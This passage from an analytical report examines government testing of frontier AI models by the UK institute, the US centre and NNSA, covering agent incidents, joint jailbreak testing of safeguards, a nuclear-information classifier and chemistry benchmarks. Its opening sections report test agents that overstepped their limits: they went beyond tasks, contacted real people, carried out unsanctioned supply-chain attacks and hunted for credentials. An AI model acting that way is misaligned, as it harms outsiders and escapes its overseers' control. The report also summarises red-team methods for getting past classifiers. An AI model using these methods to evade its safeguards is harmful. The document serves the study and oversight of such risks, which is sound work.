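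The institute also reported its own mistakes. In some runs, staff had written the task instructions wrongly, which led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Monitoring was general rather than live, and the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. These errors explain only part of what happened, because some agents misbehaved even when their instructions were correct. The institute concluded that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, but it could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

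Both models had already been released when the institute published its findings on 4 August, but it had tested them in configurations that the public could not buy. It named both developers and gave a separate count for each. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), OpenAI published a post about another testing incident on the same day. OpenAI may have known when the report was coming, or OpenAI and the institute may both have been responding to similar disclosures that summer.

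The institute planned an outside review of the events with METR, the non-profit evaluator, and Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* announced that the company would also examine the records. On 23 October the institute published a further study of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Review by several parties is healthy here because the institute was judging a test its own staff had set up badly and Anthropic would be judging its own model.

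### GPT-6 Astra before release

For its next report of this kind, the AI Security Institute used only simulated targets. The institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and published a post on 28 September, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations". A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they trust. The institute used a new evaluation of its own and found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

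OpenAI had given a more favourable account in *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, writing that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, describes one set of results consistent with that account. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra's behaviour produced 34 serious warnings and Sol's produced 73, but Astra searched for login credentials more often.

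Both accounts can be right, because OpenAI and the institute compared Astra with its predecessors in different situations, which was enough to reverse the ranking. OpenAI described an average over many kinds of work, while the institute looked at a narrow situation in which a model has a hard goal and an improper way to reach it. The average is more useful to a firm that wants an assistant to handle invoices, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software have more reason to care about the institute's finding, because they would be the targets.

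OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September and revised it six days later. Among other changes, the revised *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The institute had the chance to warn OpenAI before the release, but the post giving its own full account appeared 25 days after the card, too late to inform the first customers.

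### How many findings stay private

The reports on the July incident and on Astra show that the institute can publish criticism of a partner under its own name and identify the model. Partners are therefore unlikely to have a veto over all bad news, but the evidence is as consistent with a narrower veto over trade secrets or timing as it is with no veto.

The published findings show much less about what the institute leaves out. When Narayan told Parliament in October 2025 that the institute had tested more than 30 models, its list of posts included only two reports devoted to a named model from a leading developer, one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on o1. The list up to late October 2026 has eight posts centred on named models from Anthropic or OpenAI. No title or summary names a Google model, although Google DeepMind says the institute has tested its most capable models since 2023. The results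 of those tests may have been dull, or they may form part of studies that compare many models. Google may also have asked for more confidentiality than the other developers.

Some findings went to the companies first. In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that testing had identified "a large number" of vulnerabilities in AI models, according to Parallel Parliament. A tester who finds a way past a model's safeguards should tell the developer before publishing the finding, and some details should never be published. The institute could still publish how many weaknesses it had found, how many the developer had fixed and how long that took, none of which would help an attacker. The total number of tests is also vague. In April 2026, six months after Narayan's first answer, ministers were still saying "over 30 models" (Parallel Parliament).

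The published reports are also unrepresentative of the unpublished ones. The institute is more likely to publish a report on a model that is much more capable than its predecessors, or on an incident that outsiders already know about. It had little choice about disclosing the July incident, because its agents had contacted members of the public and it had to notify GitHub, where much of this took place. The Astra report is stronger evidence of independence, because all the targets were simulated and the institute could have withheld the findings.

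### The loss of access in September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which the institute had not tested, for approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relied on the Financial Times, the company had declined to submit the model, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. The launch came four weeks after the report on Mythos 5, and the timing raises the question of whether Anthropic was punishing the institute for its candour.

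US policy is a better explanation for the refusal. In June the US government had temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the dispute, reports that only vetted American organisations received Mythos 5.1 at first. Some British officials suspected, without confirmation, that the US government had asked for the restriction. Anthropic declined to comment on the institute's exclusion, but it had said the week before that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. On 9 September, when Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported the refusal, Anthropic promised to give wide-ranging access to the outside body that had reviewed OpenAI's security incidents,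 which it probably would not have done if it only wanted to avoid scrutiny.

The problem soon spread to OpenAI, which had let the institute test Astra only weeks earlier. On 25 September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would give the institute its new models. The institute published its criticism of Astra three days later, although it had good reason to avoid offending OpenAI. By 12 October it was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* described this as the reversal of a White House ban, after lobbying by Narayan.

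If that description is right, a foreign government can end the UK institute's access by telling a developer to stop, even if the developer is willing to cooperate. A British law could require developers to provide the models they sell in the UK, but it would not remove US export controls, and a company caught between the two governments might delay its British launch.

Ministers have been hesitant about such a law. Patrick Vallance, as science minister, told lawmakers that testing might remain voluntary even after planned legislation gave the institute a statutory basis, MLex reported. In August 2026, after the incident report, Narayan defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a legal requirement (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)). A House of Commons committee later took a firmer view, listing the lack of statutory powers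 to access models among ten weaknesses in UK safeguards and calling for a new regulator, separate from the institute, with the power to delay or prohibit a release (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*).

Under that plan, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules, so the people who ask a developer for help with a test could not also block its product. At the end of November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking AI companies to be transparent and offering them independent evaluation by the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

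## Joint tests of safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described how government testers had tried to get past its safeguards and how it had fixed the weaknesses they found. The testers came from the UK AI Security Institute and the US centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The 2024 agreements had provided for this kind of feedback to the companies.

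OpenAI worked with each government on a different problem. The US centre looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer and visits websites for its user. The UK institute tested the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and the GPT-5 model from helping with biological weapons. At Anthropic, both governments tested Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks. They tested several versions on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept testing afterwards.

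### What the companies gave the testers

According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the UK institute saw much more than an ordinary attacker, who sees only the model's answer or refusal. The institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some safeguards so that the testers could examine others separately, and it disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts.

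Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists similar help. The company gave testers models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, documents on how the safeguards fit together, and a record of known weaknesses. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores, which, unlike a refusal alone, show whether an attack came close to working.

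The companies also largely defined what counted as a failure. The UK institute looked for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on many harmful requests, but OpenAI's policies determined which biological requests were harmful. Anthropic gave its testers specific prohibited requests and the criteria for judging the answers. This approach makes sense for fixing a classifier, since engineers have to know which rule it failed to enforce, but it does not test whether the rule is strict enough. Anthropic did get some broader advice, including on where its assumptions about threats needed more evidence.

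### From finding to repair

The US centre had early access to ChatGPT Agent and later tested the released product. It found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. At first the centre thought OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless, but after more work its staff built an attack that succeeded about half the time. They reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

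If the test had ended earlier, the centre would have recorded the two bugs as harmless. Severity ratings therefore depend partly on how much time testers have and on who does the rating. Customers may have been exposed before the repair, because the product was already available. OpenAI does not say how long the flaws had existed or whether anyone else had found them.

The UK institute's work with OpenAI ran from May through the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again. The institute produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI sorted them by priority and, depending on the report, changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or retrained classifiers. It also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure whether its monitoring was improving.

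Anthropic describes five kinds of finding but does not say how many individual weaknesses there were or how long they took to repair. Testers bypassed early classifiers, evaded Anthropic's standard detection methods, disguised harmful requests, designed attacks around its particular defences, and improved attacks automatically. One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single fault. Anthropic and the testers were in contact daily during critical phases.

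| Step | US centre and ChatGPT Agent | UK institute and OpenAI's biological safeguards | Both governments and Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | Two flaws | More than a dozen reports | Five kinds, no total |
| Who ranked severity | Centre judged whether the flaws were usable | OpenAI | No information |
| Who repaired | OpenAI, within one business day | OpenAI, no repair times | Anthropic, no repair times |
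| Who retested | No information | UK institute, on successive prototypes | Both governments tested successive versions |
| Who gave the public the findings | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Neither company says that it fixed every weakness the testers reported. OpenAI describes the kinds of fixes that followed "some" of the reports but doesn't say how many, if any, remained open. Anthropic comes closer to disclosing an unfixed weakness. The testers had recently found an effective universal jailbreak, and Anthropic wrote that it was "using" this to improve its safeguards, which suggests that the fix was unfinished.

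### What the governments published

The two governments published almost nothing about the results. AISI welcomed the companies' posts and referred readers to them for details. Thirteen days later, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) did the same. Neither statement contains any findings, so the number of flaws, the success rate and the repair time all come from OpenAI.

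NIST wrote that the centre's task was to protect the private sector from AI security risks and that it had "assisted American AI developers" for a year. It also said the centre had completed its evaluations in partnership with the UK institute, but OpenAI credits the centre alone with the ChatGPT Agent findings. NIST may have meant the work at Anthropic, where both governments took part.

The UK institute's overall judgement appears only in OpenAI's post, which says the institute believed that the biological safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready. Safeguards can improve a great deal and still be too weak, and OpenAI gives no success rate from the start or end of the work that would let readers judge whether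 these were strong enough.

The institutes' 2024 report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more open and gave the success rates of their attacks. By 2025 the testers knew far more about the safeguards but told the public less. Part of the reason may be that details of biological safeguards are sensitive, but the institutes could still have published a success rate under their own names.

### The system cards of 2026

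OpenAI later reported that the UK institute had tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release in April 2026. In six hours, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had given them. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

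OpenAI still released the model, after its internal safety group found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Other outside testers had run campaigns too, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks those testers had verified. This is reassuring about the attacks in those campaigns, but the card contains no report that anyone successfully retested the final safeguards against the UK institute's attack.

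OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the failed check, which it could have left out. But the card describes the safeguard test in only four sentences, and OpenAI uses one of them to affirm its commitment to working with the institute. The same card has several paragraphs on the institute's tests of GPT-5.5's hacking ability, with scores, margins of error and limitations.

The safeguards failed on all the malicious requests, which is hard to blame on an unfair test because OpenAI supplied the requests itself. If the safeguards had passed, the result might only have shown that the model handled cases its developer had anticipated.

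According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company responds to reported jailbreaks by reproducing the attack, reducing the risk and testing again. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one standard AI chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. No government institute is likely to match that effort. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked. This regression testing can catch the return of an old weakness but provides little evidence about new ones. OpenAI partly addressed this limitation in a separate test by taking half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data.

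Transformer noted that the UK institute's findings appear in the GPT-5.6 card and Anthropic's cards for Mythos and Fable. The exchange the companies described in 2025 therefore continued at least until September 2026, when the institute temporarily lost access to new models.

That loss affected repairs as well as oversight. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* notes that a later review can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before launch. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent in one day, which shows that some problems can be fixed quickly in a product already on sale. Restructuring a whole safeguard system, as Anthropic did, probably takes longer.

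### Whether inside access finds more

The companies argue that close cooperation makes the tests stronger. Anthropic wrote that its documents kept testers from "searching blindly for weaknesses", and OpenAI wrote that inside access helped the UK institute find failures that malicious users would struggle to reach. Both companies have an interest in making the arrangement look good, but a test by outsiders supports their claim.

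FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, tested four leading models in July 2026 with combinations of more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It ran 1,500 attacks on each model and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

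Yet the UK institute had found vulnerabilities in both GPT-5.6 and the Fable models. The comparison isn't exact, because FAR.AI deliberately used basic attacks and some of the institute's findings may have been narrower than a universal jailbreak. Still, anyone who relied only on FAR.AI's test could have concluded that these safeguards had no serious weaknesses.

Companies that invite testers to attack their safeguards probably spend more on safeguards anyway, so it would also be wrong to credit government testing with the whole gap between the four models.

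Inside access makes the results harder to interpret, because a real attacker cannot read the monitor's reasoning or ask OpenAI to stop banning accounts. A weakness that an informed tester finds in six hours might take a criminal months to find. The developer can fairly point this out, but it can also use the argument to play down almost any finding. It is best to test twice, first with inside access to find the weakness and then under ordinary conditions to see how much protection remains.

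Unlike the governments, FAR.AI could publish a ranking and name the two models that did badly, which was a clear advantage. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, complained that there was "remarkably little independent, systematic evidence" on how well safeguards work. The governments probably already have some of that evidence.

### Repairing a product and judging it

The objection to close cooperation is that testers become part of the team whose product they are supposed to judge. Anthropic lists both the UK institute and the US centre among the "independent organizations" that evaluate its models. They are independent in that governments employ their staff, but the testers also helped improve the classifiers. If they later declared the classifiers inadequate, they would be criticising a system they had spent months helping to strengthen.

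The 2025 work does not show that this made the testers lenient. They reported serious weaknesses, and the UK institute was still breaking OpenAI's safeguards in 2026. The concern applies more to deciding whether a product is ready than to finding faults in it.

A tester's independence matters relatively little when the goal is to repair a safeguard. Both sides want to find the fault, and they can check the repair by trying the attack again. A tester who is friendly with the developer's engineers may even do better work, because the engineers will explain more. Independence matters more for a verdict on release. Someone must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and rerunning an attack cannot settle any conflict between the developer's interest in launching and the public's interest in waiting.

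A verdict also depends on weaknesses that nobody has found yet. Their number can be estimated by comparing two teams' findings, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. If a team working closely with a developer finds 12 weaknesses, and a second team then finds 8, of which 6 were already on the first team's list, the first team had found three-quarters of the second team's results. If it found the same share of all weaknesses, there are 12 ÷ 0.75 = 16 in total, and 2 remain undiscovered. If the lists have only 2 weaknesses in common, the same method gives 12 ÷ 0.25 = 48, with 30 undiscovered.

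The estimate works only if the second team chooses where to look. If the developer directs both teams to the same weak points, their lists will overlap heavily even when many other weaknesses remain. Some weaknesses are also so hard to find that both teams will miss them, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Anthropic gave government testers its list of known vulnerabilities. This was sensible when the goal was to fix problems, because the testers didn't have to rediscover old ones. A team advising on release should not see that list until it has finished its own search.

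That team would still need the unprotected models and the technical documents. It would be independent because it had no part in the repairs and could publish a bad result without the developer's approval. The UK institute and the US centre could each assign separate staff to the two jobs, but both teams would depend on the same company for access.

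## The nuclear-information classifier built by Anthropic and NNSA

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, spent about a year testing Anthropic's Claude models and then gave the company a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates harmful conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The government thus decided which requests counted as harmful, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic largely made that decision when government testers attacked the safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

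### From red teaming to a working classifier

The work became public in November 2024 through Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA had been red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment since April to find out whether people could use the model to help them develop a weapon. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment. The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had unveiled that model in June 2024, so this part of the testing seems to have come too late to affect its launch.

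NNSA staff red-teamed models supplied by Anthropic. Anthropic did not disclose the findings but told Axios it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

NNSA then drew on the red teaming to write a list of indicators. According to Anthropic, these distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

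This step probably shaped the classifier more than any other, and NNSA controlled it. If only weapons designers asked about some obscure property of a metal, a question about it would be an excellent warning sign. But putting it on the list would tell Anthropic's staff that the property matters, and if that is secret, NNSA would have to leave it off. Anthropic cannot know how many signs are missing for this reason. The list also came from a year of conversations with older Claude models, and Anthropic's announcement gives no schedule for updating it.

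Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, which the company compares to an email spam filter. Such a system typically gives each conversation a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it flags a conversation. A lower cut-off catches more people trying to build weapons, but it also flags more harmless conversations, such as those with physics students. Anthropic does not explain who chose the cut-off or how.

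NNSA could not share classified information, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic generated these from examples that NNSA had provided. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched each prompt's expected label, harmful or harmless. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response, and the two sides repeated the process.

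Anthropic then deployed the classifier experimentally on what it calls "a percentage of Claude traffic". It does not give the percentage or explain what happens to a user when the classifier flags a conversation, which greatly affects how serious a mistake is.

### What the accuracy figures can support

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. The text of the announcement doesn't state how many prompts were harmful, but the percentages allow a rough estimate. The calculations below use the published figures, and Anthropic has not confirmed the resulting counts.

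If there were no false alarms, the classifier's only errors were the 5.2 per cent of harmful prompts that it missed. Those errors were 3.8 per cent of the whole test, so harmful prompts made up about 73 per cent of it (0.038 ÷ 0.052).

The published detection rate of 94.8 per cent and overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent would be consistent with a test of 315 prompts, 230 harmful and 85 harmless, in which the classifier missed 12 harmful prompts and made no other errors.

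Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the classifier's true false-alarm rate on prompts like these were 1 per cent, it would still have a 43 per cent chance of flagging none of the 85. At a true rate of 3.5 per cent, that chance would be about 5 per cent, so by the usual 95 per cent standard the test rules out only rates above about 3.5 per cent.

That uncertainty matters mainly because harmful conversations are, as Anthropic points out, rare. Suppose people have 100,000 conversations with Claude on nuclear subjects, and in 100 of them someone wants help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 of those 100. The table shows how many false alarms it would also raise.

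| True false-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 3.5% | 3,500 | 3% |

The published result is compatible with every row. In the first row, a reviewer could treat each alarm as a serious threat, while in the last, the reviewer would read more than 30 innocent conversations for each harmful one. If only 10 of the 100,000 conversations were harmful, the share of alarms that were genuine at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would drop from 49 to 9 per cent.

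Anthropic concluded from the test that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but 85 prompts are too few to show this. Ruling out a false-alarm rate above 0.1 per cent would have required the system to classify about 3,000 harmless prompts without a mistake. Generating those prompts would have been easy, but someone at NNSA would have had to check the labels.

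The overall accuracy figure, which most coverage led with, is the least useful of the three because it depends heavily on the mix of prompts. In the hypothetical traffic above, a classifier that labelled every conversation harmless would be 99.9 per cent accurate but would miss every harmful one.

The detection rate is based on more prompts and is more reliable. The classifier missed 12 of 230 harmful prompts, or 5.2 per cent, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 9 per cent for the true miss rate. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* first described the 5.2 per cent as harmless conversations that the tool had marked harmful, and Axios later corrected the story. The two errors have very different consequences, since a false positive wastes a reviewer's time and a miss lets a dangerous conversation through.

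But the rate applies to prompts that, in Anthropic's words, were "clear examples" of harmful and harmless exchanges. Someone who suspects they are being monitored will disguise their questions, perhaps by spreading them over several conversations or presenting them as research for a novel. Anthropic does not report whether the 300 or so prompts included any attempts at disguise.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic kept the test separate from the classifier's development. Anthropic refined the classifier after each round of NNSA's feedback. If the published scores come from the same prompts that guided those changes, they will be too high because the classifier had already been adjusted to handle those prompts. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. In its own account, Anthropic mentions them only for testing and does not say whether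 it held back a fresh set for the final measurement.

### False alarms over the news

The classifier raised false alarms in real use. According to Anthropic, events in the Middle East led people to ask Claude about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system then reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified the ones about the news as harmless.

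Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, and the second review is a sensible fix. A fairly high false-alarm rate at the first stage may be tolerable if an alarm leads to another look and not to a banned account. The second review also means that the figures for the classifier alone do not describe the system users face. That review could wrongly clear a dangerous conversation, and Anthropic gives no error rates for it.

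There is little evidence that the classifier catches real misuse. In Anthropic's one example, it flagged deliberately worrying prompts from the company's own red teamers, who were testing Claude and didn't know the classifier was running. This was a fairer test than the synthetic prompts because the red teamers had not written their questions with the classifier in mind. Still, they were employees doing routine tests, and Anthropic does not report how many of their prompts the classifier missed.

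Someone whose conversation the classifier misses would still need enriched uranium or plutonium to build a bomb, and governments have spent decades trying to control both. In the nuclear field, "safeguards" refers to these controls. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) gives their objective as deterring the spread of nuclear weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. A classifier for chatbot conversations might give some early warning of intent, but it would be a poor replacement for inspectors who count the material.

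### Whether other developers can use it

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier labs, and wanted other developers to build similar classifiers with NNSA. An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool.

Neither FedScoop nor Axios named another developer that had agreed to do so, and it may be harder than the spokesperson suggested. The useful part of the classifier is NNSA's list, which NNSA wrote to share with Anthropic's team. A description of the method without the list would help another developer much less. Sharing the list would presumably require NNSA's permission. A developer whose model anyone can download could not rely on a monitor, because users would run the model on their own computers.

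Each developer would also have to measure the false-alarm rate again for its own users. A service used mostly by programmers and one used mostly by schoolchildren will get different questions about nuclear physics, and a cut-off that suits the first could produce too many false alarms on the second.

### Who learns what NNSA finds

The published percentages cover the classifier. NNSA's tests of the models themselves are a separate matter, and here the public gets no figures.

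In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relied on NNSA. The card dates their formal partnership to February 2024, two months before the red teaming that Axios reported. Anthropic did not publish the results. It also did not see all of them, because NNSA shared "only high-level metrics and guidance" to protect sensitive information.

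NNSA therefore interpreted the tests. If it told Anthropic that a model had given a dangerous answer, the company might not be able to learn which answer or why it was dangerous, and would have to decide how to respond based on a summary. The exchange was unequal, since Anthropic wrote in the same card that it gave its outside testing partners its complete assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the unpublished parts.

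Anthropic still made the decision about release. Its safety policy at the time required stronger protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied those protections to Opus 4 as a precaution, and its published reasons were about biology. The model's system card has a dozen pages on biological tests, with scores and thresholds, but only one paragraph on nuclear and radiological tests, which gives readers no basis for disputing Anthropic's judgement on nuclear weapons.

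Nuclear risk had a smaller place in Anthropic's public assessments by the following year. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under a new version of the safety policy, covers four categories of catastrophic risk, none of them nuclear. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI models and one concerns automated research. Anthropic describes the four as its highest priorities and says other work addresses other concerns, so the omission doesn't mean it had stopped monitoring nuclear conversations.

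Anthropic may have been trying to depend less on outsiders. In July, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was recruiting analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm. Staff who understand weapons physics could write better tests and ask NNSA better questions, but they would still need security clearances to know whether some of the answers were right.

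### Why secrecy keeps outsiders from checking

US law makes nuclear weapons an unusually difficult subject for independent testing. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design can be what lawyers call "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Most other government secrets are secret only because an official decided to classify them.

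*AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper in 1976 using only public information. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

A researcher who wanted to repeat NNSA's tests would have the same problem. Anyone can ask Claude how to build a bomb, but without classified knowledge it is hard to tell whether the answer would work. The researcher could try to work out the correct answer from public sources, as Phillips did, but the resulting answer key might also be secret. Publishing the test, or even explaining the score in detail, could be a crime.

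Secrecy also makes a good score harder to interpret. Anthropic does not disclose whether NNSA received versions of Claude with the safeguards removed, so if a model revealed nothing dangerous, outsiders could not tell whether its safeguards worked or it had little dangerous information to reveal.

The government has most of the control over nuclear-related AI tests because NNSA knows which questions matter, can judge the answers, and decides what to tell Anthropic. Developers, by contrast, had most of the control in the 2025 safeguards work.

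That makes it harder for a developer to weaken a test, but it gives the public no more information, and it can even suit the developer, because unfavourable findings stay as secret as favourable ones. In its 2025 card, Anthropic presents the partnership as evidence of its "commitment to rigorous third-party testing", and readers have to take the rigour on trust. NNSA also has an interest in the results, since it might be slow to admit that its tests had missed something. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios in 2024 that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". That is true, but it also means that nobody outside the government could easily correct the agency.

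Much of the information that NNSA and Anthropic have not published is unrelated to weapon design. NNSA could publish a dated list of the models it has tested, so that readers could see which tests came before release. It could also say whether it recommended changes and whether Anthropic made them. Anthropic could publish the number of alarms its classifier raised in a month and the share that reviewers judged genuine, which would replace the guesses in the table above with a measurement. For results that must stay secret, someone outside the project with the right clearance, such as the Energy Department's inspector general, could check NNSA's work and report in general terms on its quality.

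### The government's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute unrelated to nuclear safety threatened the arrangement in 2026. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The Defense Department had demanded unrestricted use of Claude, and Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance.

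A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). It isn't obvious that the president's order should have covered the nuclear work, because testing a product the public uses is different from relying on it to do the agency's own job. But the order was to stop working with the technology altogether, with six months to phase it out, and a cautious official could easily have read it as including the tests.

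The department, which tests Claude for nuclear risks, was also a customer and had many ordinary uses of the model to review. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory with nearly 10,000 scientists and researchers, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

The order did not last long. On 26 March, a federal court in California paused it, and the General Services Administration, which buys technology for the government, restored Anthropic's earlier status, according to the agency. Some security agencies kept working with the company despite new disputes. In June, the government restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's latest models. That month, an unnamed official confirmed that the company had worked with US intelligence agencies to test classified computer systems. Anthropic's Mythos model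 found weaknesses within hours, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026).

By October, relations with the Energy Department looked friendly again. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a commitment of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for using AI in science. It remains unclear how the review affected NNSA's tests. When it first joined the Genesis Mission, Anthropic had listed the classifier among "past projects" with the department, which may mean only that the two sides had finished building it.

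Anthropic can keep running the classifier without NNSA's help, but it would have a harder time replacing the red teaming. In 2025 the company had no nuclear evaluations of its own, so if NNSA had stopped red teaming in spring 2026, Anthropic might have released new Claude models without a nuclear evaluation by anyone who knew the right answers.

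## Chemistry and biology tests built jointly with government scientists

The born-secret rule covers nuclear weapons but not chemistry or biology, so government scientists can say more in public about how they test AI models in those fields. They have developed at least two such tests with companies. One is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions for AI models, which the data company Scale AI published in October 2026. In another, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of NNSA's weapons laboratories, asked ten people to genetically alter bacteria and gave half of them OpenAI's ChatGPT.

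### DualChem

Scale developed DualChem with the US centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name refers to dual-use chemistry, knowledge that can serve good or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous, on subjects such as designing and synthesising molecules. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of a question about how to synthesise a protein, because the same process could produce a good or bad material.

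Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best scored about 67 per cent. The models' assessments of how serious a question was often differed from those of experts, and the models usually answered even when they identified a possible dual use. Sehwag found that they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, although she had expected them to be.

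A model may be right to answer a dual-use question, since most people who ask one are probably chemists or students, but it should give some weight to the risk.

The accuracy scores are harder to interpret. FedScoop does not report whether the questions were multiple-choice. If each had four options, a model that could answer a third of the questions and guessed the rest would score 50 per cent on average. If the models had to write their own answers, the same score would mean they could answer half. It is also unclear whether Scale counted refusals as wrong answers.

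Sehwag said that Scale also wanted to learn how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Accuracy alone cannot measure that, because a model that answers two-thirds of the questions correctly adds little if a novice could find the same answers with a search engine.

### What the government decided
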